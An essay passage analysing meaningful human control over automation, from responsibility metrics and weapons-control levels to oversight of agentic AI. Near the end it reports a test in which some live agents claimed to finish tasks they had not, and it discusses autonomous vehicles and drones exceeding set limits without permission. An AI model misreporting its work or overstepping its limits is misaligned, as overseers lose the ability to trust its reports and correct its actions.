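Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a fraction for how much of what happens is due to the person rather than the machine. They base it on how uncertain you would still be about the outcome if you knew everything the automation contributed to the decision. If no uncertainty would remain, the person added nothing, and the more that would remain, the more the outcome must have depended on the person.

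The measure divides the uncertainty that is left by the uncertainty that you started with:

responsibility = H(Z | A) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, A is the information from the automation, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about Z once we know A, and the bottom is the total uncertainty about Z. If an outcome has two possibilities, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

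Take an analyst who decides whether to approve strikes and has software that advises her. The software recommends a strike half the time, and she departs from both kinds of advice equally often. Approval and refusal are then equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If she departs from the advice 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, which is about 0.47. Her share of the responsibility is therefore about 0.47 as well. The same calculation gives these scores for other analysts:

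| How often the analyst departs from the advice | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time (she flips a coin) | 1 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| Always | 0 |

The first few rows look reasonable. Someone who always follows the machine's advice makes no difference to the outcome, and someone who disagrees even occasionally has a noticeable share of the control. But an analyst who ignores the software and flips a coin gets the highest possible score, although nobody would say she controls the strikes. An analyst who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the advice can predict what she will do.

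Douer and Meyer exclude the coin by assumption. Their theoretical scores are for a rational person who is trying to achieve something and who makes the best use of her own information and the machine's. They also assume full knowledge of how well the person and the machine perform. Under these assumptions, a high score does mean that the person's judgement made a difference. But they are assuming that she understands the machine and uses it sensibly, and whether she does is a large part of what an assessment of meaningful human control has to find out.

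The coin is an extreme case of something real people do. In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer asked volunteers to classify items with the help of systems of varying quality. Volunteers who were poor at the task relied too little on systems that were much better than they were, which raised their responsibility scores above the optimal level.

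A low score can be just as hard to interpret. Two analysts might each reject 1% of the recommendations. One checks every target carefully and agrees with the software because it is usually right. The other approves recommendations without looking and rejects one only when she presses the wrong button. Both score 0.08. Wood would say that only the second has handed over her decision to the machine, and the first also seems to do better on tracing. Suryana similarly concluded from driving-simulator experiments that data on drivers' behaviour captured some aspects of tracking but could not reveal tracing. Douer and Meyer's number is based entirely on behaviour, so it has the same limitation.

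It would be unfair to blame them for this, because they offer the number as a measure of causal responsibility rather than meaningful human control. They use it partly to criticise the idea of such control. When they applied the model to decisions about autonomous weapons, the human share was often low even where people had been given major tasks. They concluded that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop or requiring meaningful human control are misleading. This follows if control means making a difference that the machine doesn't make, but not on the tracking account, where the relevant people can have control and still have little to correct because the machine already does what they have reason to want.

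### Whether responsibility comes in degrees

A more philosophical argument for the degree view starts from the fact that we ordinarily say one person is more responsible for something than another. Coates and Swenson (2013), in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility*, complain that theories of moral responsibility have neglected these comparisons and focused on the minimum that makes someone responsible at all. They extend John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which is also the basis for tracking and tracing. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible only if she can recognise reasons and act on them. Coates and Swenson add that how responsible she is depends on how well she can do both.

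Suppose Ann and Ben both steal from the till at work. Ann would have left the money alone if she had thought a customer was watching. Ben, who has a gambling addiction, would have done so only if a police officer had been standing next to him. Each would respond to some reason not to steal. Coates and Swenson compare people like this by asking how different the world would have to be for the person to act otherwise when given a sufficient reason to. It would take a small difference for Ann and a large one for Ben, so Ben reacts less well to reasons and, other things being equal, is less responsible. The ability to recognise reasons also varies, and they judge it by how intelligible the pattern is in what a person counts as a reason.

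This gives holders of the degree view an argument:

1. Meaningful human control is the control people need in order to be properly responsible for what a system does.
2. People are more or less responsible depending on how responsive they are to reasons.
3. So the control that makes people responsible also comes in degrees.

A story in the 2018 paper on truck platoons gives the argument some support. John leads a platoon delivering cargo to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the exit shown on the road signs and decides to take the next one, but he tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face. A few of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow John and end up stuck in a provincial town, and the head of the company fires every driver who failed to arrive on time. Calvert and colleagues use the story to compare different notions of control,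 but it also suggests that responsibility comes in degrees. John knew what he was doing and could easily have done otherwise. The drivers who followed him could have noticed the mistake, as their colleagues did, but the truck in front hid most of the road. It seems right to blame them less than John, and perhaps only a little.

The argument doesn't remove the threshold, however. Coates and Swenson add degrees to a theory that already has a minimum, and a person who falls below it isn't responsible at all. Ann and Ben are both above the minimum, so it makes sense to ask which of them is more to blame. Someone who thinks control is either meaningful or not can accept everything Coates and Swenson say and treat their degrees as differences among people who have enough control.

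The third step also does not follow directly from the second. Coates and Swenson write about how well a *person* responds to reasons, while tracking is about how well a *machine* responds to people's reasons. If the software in Ann's car gets worse at recognising cyclists, Ann is no less able to recognise and act on reasons. The conclusion requires a further premise, that a person who acts through a machine is less responsible for the result when the machine responds less well to her reasons. That is often plausible, but not always. If Ann knows about the fault and turns the system on anyway, she may be more to blame for hitting a cyclist than if the software had worked well and the collision had been a freak accident.

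### What a score permits

The main weakness of the degree view is that a score alone does not determine whether a system should be permitted. A car that scores 0.6 for meaningful human control may or may not be fit for the road, and even the car with the highest score may be too dangerous to use.

Holders of the view can reply that it does give practical guidance, since it implies that designers should achieve as much control as they can. In their 2023 chapter, Calvert and colleagues ask car makers to make optimising meaningful human control an explicit design objective. They also ask governments to consider requiring processes and checks for such control, with a clear and enforceable action plan from each manufacturer. A regulator could punish a company that had no plan, or that chose a worse design when a better one was available, without setting a minimum score. Unlike a pass mark, this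 rule would also give companies a reason to keep improving.

A rule that requires everyone to do their best answers the question of how much control is enough, but it has odd results. Suppose that one company could build a car that scores 0.8 but lazily builds one that scores 0.6, while a less capable company does its best and reaches 0.3. The rule forbids the first car and allows the second, although the second is more dangerous to people on the road. The regulator could avoid this by comparing each car with the option of not selling it at all, but would then have to set a threshold below which nobody should sell a car.

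The word "can" is also a problem, because a company can nearly always add another sensor, another backup or another week of driver training. If it had to add all of them, it would never finish the car. It may reasonably stop at some point, but the instruction to increase control can't be its reason for stopping.

A better reply is that engineers could measure control and leave legislators to decide how much to require. A breathalyser is not defective because parliament has to set the legal limit. This reply is a strong defence of a scale's usefulness, but anyone who makes it accepts most of what the threshold view claims, because somebody still has to draw a line and give reasons for it.

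People who hold the degree view often write as though there were a threshold. The 2018 platoon paper recommends that each part of the system respond to as many relevant reasons as possible, "to obtain sufficient MHC". The 2023 chapter recommends safety buffers so that a vehicle doesn't drift out of meaningful human control, which is possible only if such control has a boundary. Calvert wants designers to increase the degree of control, but he begins by saying that maintaining a minimal level is vital.

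Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report a verdict of this kind from a workshop with eleven invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The participants judged drivers' control over cars at SAE Levels 2 and 3 to be "often not meaningful". They said that many drivers misunderstand their role or trust the car too much, and that some don't even know which mode it is in. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions but the driver still has to take over when necessary, and the participants thought it unrealistic to expect drivers to do so. Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the participants' statements don't necessarily reflect their own views, so the workshop doesn't show that Calvert and Zgonnikov contradict themselves. But a regulator can infer from "often not meaningful" that something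 has to change, and couldn't infer that from "fairly low".

None of this makes it wrong to measure control by degrees, but anyone who uses the measurements to allow or forbid something also needs a view about how much control is enough. Calvert hints at one when he says that designers should decide whether to include backup systems by considering what would happen if control were lacking, and how far that would be acceptable. A robot lawnmower that doesn't do what its owner wants may ruin a flower bed, while a platoon of trucks that doesn't do what its drivers want could kill people, so the trucks presumably need much more control than the lawnmower.

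## The view that the required level depends on the situation

People who hold the context view think that how much control is enough depends on the situation, generalising from cases like the lawnmower and the truck platoon. Diplomats have moved in the same direction. *Meaningful Human Command* notes that the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

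Few would deny that context matters, but a useful account must explain which features of a situation matter and how they change the control required. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, gives the most developed answer, though only for weapons. It criticises other proposals for applying one formula to every weapon and every use of it. The Dutch government, for example, located meaningful control in the planning of an attack. That may work for a bridge whose position the planners know, but it works badly for a weapon that circles for hours looking for targets while civilians come and go below. A rule that a person must always pick the target would be too strict, because it would forbid Phalanx and Iron Dome, the American and Israeli systems that shoot down incoming shells and rockets, and so far nobody has seriously disputed that these are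 lawful.

### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three common objections to autonomous weapons and derive a job for the human from each.

The weapon may make a mistake that a person would easily notice, so someone has to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. There also has to be someone who can be held legally responsible for what the weapon does. Finally, Amoroso and Tamburrini think that only a moral agent should make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. A machine is not a moral agent, and a person it attacks can't appeal to their shared humanity.

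They want a human to do all three jobs in every situation, but how closely the human has to be involved to do them can vary. This gives the context view a fixed standard, so the required level of control isn't arbitrary. Changes in the situation also affect the jobs differently. Better sensors would leave the human with fewer failures to prevent, but the weapon still wouldn't be a moral agent.

### Sharkey's five levels

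To describe how closely a human is involved, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group to which they both belong. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out five levels, with less human control at each step:

1. A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack. This is Sharkey's ideal. The person knows what is happening in the target area, has time to think, and can call the attack off.
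2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey accepts this only if the person really deliberates. He worries about ranked lists, because people tend to take whatever is at the top.
3. Software selects one target and a person must approve it before the attack. Sharkey rejects this because people come to trust the computer and stop looking for evidence against it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Sharkey rejects this too. The attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.
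5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no human involvement. Sharkey rejects this as well.

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. People under time pressure rely on fast, automatic thinking, which leads them to suppress doubt and invent explanations. An operator who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. Sharkey also cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

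Sharkey uses the scale to support a threshold somewhere within level 2, which applies in every situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini use almost the same scale but let the required level vary with the situation. They also reword the last two levels. At their level 4, a person supervises the weapon and can override it, and they don't mention a time limit. At their level 5, the software works towards goals that people set when they planned the mission or switched the weapon on.

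### From a situation to a level

Each of their rules has the form "if the situation is like this, then this level of control is required". The "if" part has three kinds of input:

- *What* the weapon is for: whether it attacks or defends, whether its targets are people, and whether planners already know the targets or the weapon has to find them.
- *Where* it operates: above all, whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and how predictable the surroundings are.
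- *How* it works: for example, whether it waits in the air for a target to appear, relies on machine learning, or acts as part of a swarm.

By default, the rules require level 1 or 2, but states can agree on exceptions. Level 3 may be enough when people chose the target during planning, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Level 3 may also be enough against people in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, where the operator has to check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Level 4 may be acceptable for purely defensive systems. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, unless people have restricted the time and area so tightly that the choice of target is really theirs.

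A warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, is defensive, its targets carry no people, and it operates on the open sea. It doesn't roam in search of targets or learn from experience. The rules therefore allow level 4, at which a sailor watches the gun and can stop it.

No exception applies to a drone that flies over a town for two hours, looks for enemy fighters and attacks those it recognises. It is an offensive weapon, its targets are people nobody has identified in advance, and there are civilians throughout the town. The drone may search the town and suggest targets, but a person has to choose whom to attack. Sharkey gives an example of what could otherwise go wrong, in which a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

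Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Situation | Least human control that the rules might allow |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles on the open sea | Level 4 |
| The same gun against boats with crews | Level 3 |
| Drone searching for fighters in a town | Level 2 |
| A similar weapon in an empty desert, without long searches or machine learning | Level 3 |
| The original drone in the same desert | Probably level 2 |
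| Attack on an arms depot in the town that planners had already chosen | Level 3 |

The level of control the gun requires depends on its target. In the town, the required level depends on whether planners have already chosen the target. Removing the civilians also makes a difference, but so do the drone's long search and its reliance on machine learning. Amoroso and Tamburrini call such features a compelling reason for more control, though they don't specify how to weigh them against the absence of civilians in an empty desert.

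The original rules conflict in the second row's case. A gun that protects a ship from hostile boats is purely defensive, so level 4 might be enough, but it also fires at people on the high seas, which requires at least level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini have since limited the level 4 exception to systems that defend only against objects, which removes the conflict.

### Less time is not lower stakes

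The ship's gun targets missiles, so nobody dies if it works properly, which is a reason to think that less human control is enough. It also has to fire within seconds, so a person can do little more than watch. This time limit may seem to justify the low level of control too, but it shows only that a person can't exercise more. A drone attacking soldiers might have just as little time, and that wouldn't make its mistakes any less serious.

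Suppose a missile travels at 300 metres a second and the ship detects it six kilometres away. The crew have 20 seconds before it hits, and the gun has to fire well before then. If several missiles arrive together, a sailor who is supposed to veto mistakes will probably not catch any. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest a special regime for these, with displays that use colour to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile.

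But a gun that nobody can stop in time is effectively at level 5. To allow it, Amoroso and Tamburrini would have to explain how people can do the three jobs without a usable veto. Accountability seems manageable, because the captain decides when to switch the gun on and can answer for that decision. Moral agency matters less when the target is a missile. Preventing failures is harder, as Sharkey's example against level 4 shows. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is also a defensive system, so limiting automation to defensive systems doesn't ensure that they hit only their intended targets.

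The context view can explain what went wrong. On this view, the required level of control depends partly on whether friendly forces are present, so the rules should have required more control over Patriot, whose crew shared the sky with friendly aircraft, than over the gun of a ship alone at sea. Sharkey could answer that somebody has to notice when the situation changes, and that the people best placed to notice are still under the same time pressure.

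### Control by an organisation

Sharkey's levels describe what one person does shortly before or during an attack. Some writers think this is the wrong place to look. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, draws on military exercises, targeting courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe how NATO forces decide what to attack. The process has six phases:

1. The commander turns political aims into military objectives.
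2. Staff identify possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets.
3. They work out which weapon or other means would suit each target, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to particular forces.
5. Those forces plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the objectives.

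Debates about autonomous weapons mostly concern the fifth phase of targeting, the only one in which anyone fires a weapon. Ekelhof argues that the second phase matters at least as much. Studying an enemy's air defences or oil supply can take months, and a target goes through several rounds of review before the commander approves it. She reports an estimate that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. She would therefore rather discuss autonomous targeting than autonomous weapons.

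Some evidence suggests that the wider process matters for civilians. The American research organisation CNA (2018) examined recent military operations and concluded that human control over the trigger alone would not protect civilians adequately. It also recommended safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. This evidence is relevant to preventing failures, but it doesn't establish who should answer for a failure or whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill.

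Ekelhof changes what we measure, which can make the verdict harsher as well as more lenient. An analyst who chooses carefully from a list of targets is at level 2, which the default rule allows. But software may have selected which of thousands of images she saw, and may have labelled the people in them as combatants. An assessor who looks at the whole process could conclude that she has much less control than her level suggests. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), the United States already uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to manage and even automate its targeting workflows, while the human and organisational side of targeting has received far less attention.

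The wider view can also be more permissive. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that weapons without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided the state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapons. In the drone case, officers might have approved the town, the two-hour limit and a description of an enemy fighter without any of them considering the man with the goats.

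Amoroso and Tamburrini see a missing link of this kind in the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside an area its operator has marked out. They treat it as a borderline case but wouldn't make it an exception to the default. An early version could work only by searching in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target.

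Ekelhof warns that new technology could lead to an unacceptable loss of control if militaries introduce it carelessly, and she doesn't claim that good planning makes up for every later loss. She leaves self-defence systems out of her analysis because crews don't go through an elaborate targeting process before using them, so her account applies to the drone but not to the ship's gun.

### Meaningful human command

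*Meaningful Human Command* takes the organisational approach further and proposes replacing meaningful human control altogether with a model based on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leaves them to work out how. The subordinate could be a machine. Accountability would rest more on the controls and norms of the whole military unit and less on whether one individual can step in. The case for this is partly practical, because an enemy can jam the communications that constant supervision requires, and waiting for a person takes time.

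The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional evacuation. A commander asks a driverless vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and she chooses one that is partly hidden from the enemy. She orders it to put concealment before speed, and to contact her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down. This adds only 2 to 3% to the journey time, so it doesn't need permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, but the vehicle can't get a message through to the commander, so it takes the detour without contacting her. She approves this afterwards.

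This is plausibly what a good human driver would have done. But nobody here is choosing whom to kill, and the vehicle exceeds a limit to serve the commander's broader purpose. If the drone over the town lost contact and applied the same reasoning, it might attack someone without permission on the grounds that its commander wanted to win the battle. The commander could then approve or reject the attack only after the person had been killed.

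So this proposal assesses something different, the commander's orders and the unit's safeguards, and it also accepts less human involvement at the moment of action than Amoroso and Tamburrini's default does. Its supporters could reply that a commander can set stricter limits for an attack, such as an order never to fire without contact. That would be sensible, but they would still have to work out how strict the orders must be for each situation, just as Amoroso and Tamburrini have to work out which level of supervision each situation requires.

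### Who sets the level

A commander could set the required level of control for each mission, a government could set it for each weapon, or states could set it together. Amoroso and Tamburrini choose the last option. Their strict default applies unless states agree on an exception, so a state that wants less control has to persuade the others. They would also require states to tell one another which exceptions they want and why. States might have to keep a record of each engagement, and a treaty organisation with enough evidence of illegal use could request these records.

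All this presupposes a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini called theirs "wholly hypothetical" and noted that the United States and other major military powers had opposed one. Agreement between states also does not prove that a level of control is high enough, because states that already own missile defences have an interest in a generous exception for them.

The three jobs provide an independent check, but it may be stricter than Amoroso and Tamburrini intend. If people who approve one target at a time tend to miss the computer's mistakes, they will presumably miss them in the desert too. Even if there are no civilians there, the operator is still supposed to notice a wounded or surrendering soldier. To defend level 3, Amoroso and Tamburrini need evidence that training and better displays, both of which they require, can overcome this tendency. They also say that a weapon is incompatible with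 meaningful control if its operators can't understand its information or its reasons.

People who agree that the required level of control depends on context also disagree about which factors should count. Cook proposes judging control by time, geography and discernment. Whether a weapon is defensive isn't a separate factor on that list, so the ship's gun would have to be judged acceptable on other grounds.

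### Many thresholds instead of one

Every rule in this model sets a threshold for enough control. For the drone in the town, for example, level 2 is enough and level 3 is not. An opponent might conclude that the context view is just the threshold view applied to one situation at a time.

This is largely true, but it isn't much of an objection. The context view rejects a single threshold for every case, but it still sets thresholds, just as countries with a lower alcohol limit for new drivers still have limits. It also depends on degrees, because the rules would make no sense unless level 2 involved more control than level 3. It adds to the degree view a way to judge whether a given amount of control is enough.

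The drawback is that more boundaries have to be justified. Somebody has to decide whether a desert with one shepherd in it counts as empty, and whether ten minutes of circling is a search or an approach. The levels are also coarse. An operator who has an hour to approve a target and one who has two seconds are both at level 3, although only the first has a real chance to think. A treaty could add a minimum time, but somebody would have to justify that number too.

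Even people who hold this view don't think the situation settles everything. Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude level 5 almost everywhere. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) combines fixed and variable rules more openly. It would prohibit some systems whatever the situation, including those that target people and those that could change the conditions under which they apply force. For all other systems, users would have to understand the system and set limits that suit the situation on when, where and for how long they use it.

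### Whether context can justify anything

The United States told the UN expert group in 2018 that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of human judgment for every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite this statement and agree with it, but a state can accept it without accepting any of their rules. Suppose the army that owns the drone says that the appropriate amount of supervision in this context is none, because its enemy moves quickly and jams its signals. If "context" means whatever the army considers relevant, it is hard to show that the army is wrong.

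Amoroso and Tamburrini have a partial answer, because their rules list the relevant factors in advance. A fast enemy and a jammed signal are not listed as reasons for less control, and a complicated environment counts as a reason for more. They do think military need can justify some autonomy, as long as people can still do the three jobs. A government could try to stretch that concession, for example by describing an attack as defensive or a half-empty town as empty. Under their proposal, it would first have to get other states to accept an exception.

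Ekelhof doubts that restraint would survive a major war, because states may feel forced to rely on autonomous systems if their adversaries take more risks. Written rules can't prevent that, but their wording would affect whether other states could say an army had broken the law. An army that lets a drone choose its targets in a town has broken a law that requires a person to choose each one, but it can claim to have complied with a law that requires only an "appropriate" level of control.

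## How much responsiveness to human reasons is enough

A standard more definite than "appropriate" has to specify what there should be enough of. On the philosophical account, this is partly tracking, the system's responsiveness to human reasons. No system responds to every relevant reason all the time, so tracking needs a sufficiency criterion, a rule for how responsive a system must be. The theory behind tracking already contains such a rule for people, but not for machines.

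### How responsive a person has to be

On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it is her own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza distinguished three strengths of responsiveness:

- *Strong*: if the person had sufficient reason to act differently, she would recognise that reason and act on it.
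- *Weak*: there is at least one possible situation in which she would have sufficient reason to act differently and would do so.
- *Moderate*: she recognises reasons in a regular, understandable pattern, and there is at least one possible situation in which she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

The same process has to be at work in all these situations, so it doesn't matter how she would behave if somebody drugged her.

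Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for responsibility. A woman who knows she should stay at home and finish her tax return but goes to the pub anyway fails to act on a reason she recognises, yet she is still responsible for going. Weak responsiveness requires too little, because a man speeding through a village could meet it even if he would see a reason to slow down for one pedestrian in the road, or for three, but not for two. He responds to some reasons, but the pattern makes no sense, and we would doubt that he understands why a pedestrian is a reason to slow down. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on moderate responsiveness, which requires much more of how people recognise reasons than of how they act on them.

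They defended this difference by arguing that someone who can act on one reason to do something can act on any good reason to do it. If the woman would have stayed at home for a large enough reward, she has the general capacity to stay at home for a good reason, and her failure to use it this evening is no excuse.

Moderate responsiveness to reasons is already a standard for how much responsiveness is enough. It doesn't require people to respond to reasons as well as they can, and it isn't set as a percentage. Two people can both meet it although one is much more sensible than the other. Meeting it is therefore a range property, like being over the drink-drive limit.

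Philosophers disagree about whether the moderate standard sets the right level of responsiveness. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses Alfred Mele's objection that acting on a reason in one possible situation is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of an agoraphobic illustrates the problem. He stays indoors although he could safely rescue somebody in the street, and they count him among the people who lack control. But if he would run outside were his house on fire, then he would act on a sufficient reason to go out in at least one situation, and the moderate standard seems to make him responsible for staying in. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for a "much stronger" requirement, which it calls regular reasons-responsiveness.

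### Whether the standard carries over to machines

Fischer's theory is about people. In *My Way Precis*, he writes that they differ deeply from other animals because they engage in practical reasoning and are morally responsible for their behaviour. A car doesn't reason in this way and isn't morally responsible, so the theory doesn't directly apply to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act, much as some philosophers treat a notebook as part of its owner's memory. The whole arrangement of people and equipment then has to respond to reasons, but only the people in it are candidates for moral responsibility.

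This seems to me a reasonable way to carry over the idea of responsiveness, but the amount that Fischer and Ravizza require doesn't carry over with it. They ask for little responsiveness in how people act on the reasons they recognize, partly so that weak-willed people don't escape blame. That reason doesn't apply to a car, since nobody needs to blame it. If the car detects a pedestrian and fails to brake, it isn't weak-willed, and its driver has less control than she thought.

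A machine's capacity to respond also varies from one situation to another. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, after its software misclassified the large white vehicle as part of the sky. The car could brake for some obstacles, but that doesn't mean it had a general capacity to brake for obstacles and merely failed to use it that day. Software's success in one situation may be very weak evidence of how it will perform in the next.

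So a machine has to respond to human reasons in far more than one possible situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do require this. They rely on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. In their example, somebody watching a Wimbledon final leaves the room. While she is away, rain interrupts play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees Federer about to win, and turns off the television, believing he has won this year's final. He does go on to win it, so her belief is true, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. A machine that does the right thing by luck has the same defect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require an image classifier, for example, to give the right answer in "a great variety of possible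 worlds".

That is much stricter than Fischer and Ravizza's "at least one", but it leaves open how varied the situations must be. Their suggestion of a reasonable threshold for each purpose concerns the system's reliability, not the variety of situations.

### Three quantities that a score could measure

A tracking score could measure the share of relevant reasons a system responds to, how reliably it responds to them, or the range of situations in which it does so. The choice of measure can change which of two systems scores higher.

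Suppose a hospital is comparing two robots that carry medicines between wards. The staff have listed ten reasons that should affect how a robot behaves, such as a patient needing sleep or an emergency team needing the corridor.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant reasons it responds to | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| How often it responds when one of those reasons applies | 80% | 98% |
| Wards on which it performs this well | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

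Robot A is better by the first and last measures, and Robot B by the middle one. Suppose the hospital then tests both on a ward where both work well, and records 1,000 occasions on which exactly one of the ten reasons applied. Because some reasons are more common than others, the six that Robot B can handle might account for 950 of the occasions, and the nine that Robot A can handle for 990. Robot B would then do the right thing 931 times and Robot A only 792 times. A hospital that looked only at this result would buy Robot B and might later discover that it never makes way for an emergency team.

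More testing on the same ward wouldn't correct this, because the test weights reasons by how often they come up rather than by how much they matter. Similarly, the wolf classifier from the 2018 paper passed its test because the new photographs showed the same narrow range of situations as the old ones.

None of the three numbers captures the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require either. Suppose one car brakes late in thick fog, and another occasionally fails to respond to two pedestrians walking side by side, for no reason anyone can find. The second car may score higher on all three measures, yet people can't plan around its fault because they can't describe it. They can plan around the first car's fault by staying at home or driving themselves when it's foggy.

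I think a usable criterion would have to specify, for each reason the system must not miss, how reliably the system has to respond and in which situations, rather than set a single threshold. A hospital might accept a robot that wakes a patient once a week, but not one that blocks an emergency team once a year. However, Suryana's interviews about overtaking cyclists suggest that nobody can write a complete list of these reasons.

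### Near reasons and distant ones

The reasons on such a list also differ in how directly they bear on what the system does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange them on a "proximity scale". A driver's intention to steer right is near the car's behaviour, her plan to get home is further away, and her society's norms and values are further still. Nearer reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the behaviour. Distant reasons typically work through nearer ones, since a driver gets home by making particular turns. The scale only ranks reasons relative to one another. A vehicle on Mars may take about 14 minutes to respond to the intention of someone on Earth to steer it away from a crater, but that intention is still the nearest reason for what the vehicle does.

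Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to show how a car can track near reasons well and distant ones badly. The Tesla in the 2016 crash was responsive to its driver's near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also had a more distant reason, to arrive safely, which the car tracked badly because it didn't detect the lorry and didn't slow down and pull over when he failed to react to repeated warnings. Better automation would have tracked this distant reason better.

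Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also offer a simple rule for conflicts: the car responds to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, a tired man on his way home in such a car comes across a crash. The law requires him to stop and help, but he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. The car has done well by this rule, because the duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home, but it would have done badly by a rule that favoured drivers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that other policies are possible and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. A tracking score therefore depends on a decision about priorities that the scale doesn't provide.

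Distant reasons can also have too little effect on a score that counts every response equally. A car responds to steering and braking thousands of times on a journey, but whether it arrives safely is counted only once, so the near reasons will dominate the total.

The problem gets worse when a system carries out long tasks by itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It answers messages and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as that she is already busy or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, even though she cares a great deal about supervising them. Suppose the agent declines 30 meetings in a week and 24 of them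 are with students. An assessor who checked the refusals one at a time could approve all 30 and miss the failure.

Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to put her distant reasons into a form the agent can follow before it starts. She would write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter to her, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she looks for patterns in its record and revises the document. The first version doesn't need to get everything right. She may not have thought to include that students come first, and may learn how much this matters to her only from a week of refusals.

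This makes a full score hard to define. An agent could follow a user's written instructions perfectly and still fail to track a reason she hasn't yet noticed she has. If she later added that reason to the instructions, the same behaviour would get a lower score. The arrangement also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported finishing a task when the underlying system showed they hadn't. They think that if an agent needs this kind of oversight and nobody can yet provide it, its users should wait rather than accept less.

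### The moral operational design domain

Designers can make the list of reasons more manageable by limiting where a system operates and what it does. Engineers already define an automated car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, which might include motorways in daylight but exclude snow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a moral operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought to do. A hammer can drive in nails or injure people, but only driving in nails falls within its moral domain. For a car, the moral domain might include reasons of safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people, and these reasons can conflict.

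Designers first have to define the system's domain, which has a physical and a moral part, and then keep the system inside it. For the physical part, they can borrow methods from aviation, where software stops pilots from giving commands that would take the aircraft beyond its limits. The moral part is harder because people disagree about moral reasons and can't measure them as a sensor measures speed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore expect the boundaries to remain blurred. They say that assessing whether a system stays within its domain is "not a binary check" but requires deliberating about the system, the people and their surroundings. They also want people, not the software, to decide when the system should leave the domain.

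Even when the boundaries are blurred, somebody still has to deliberate and decide whether to switch the system on. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the answer may be no, but they rule out a mechanical test of whether a system stays within its moral domain.

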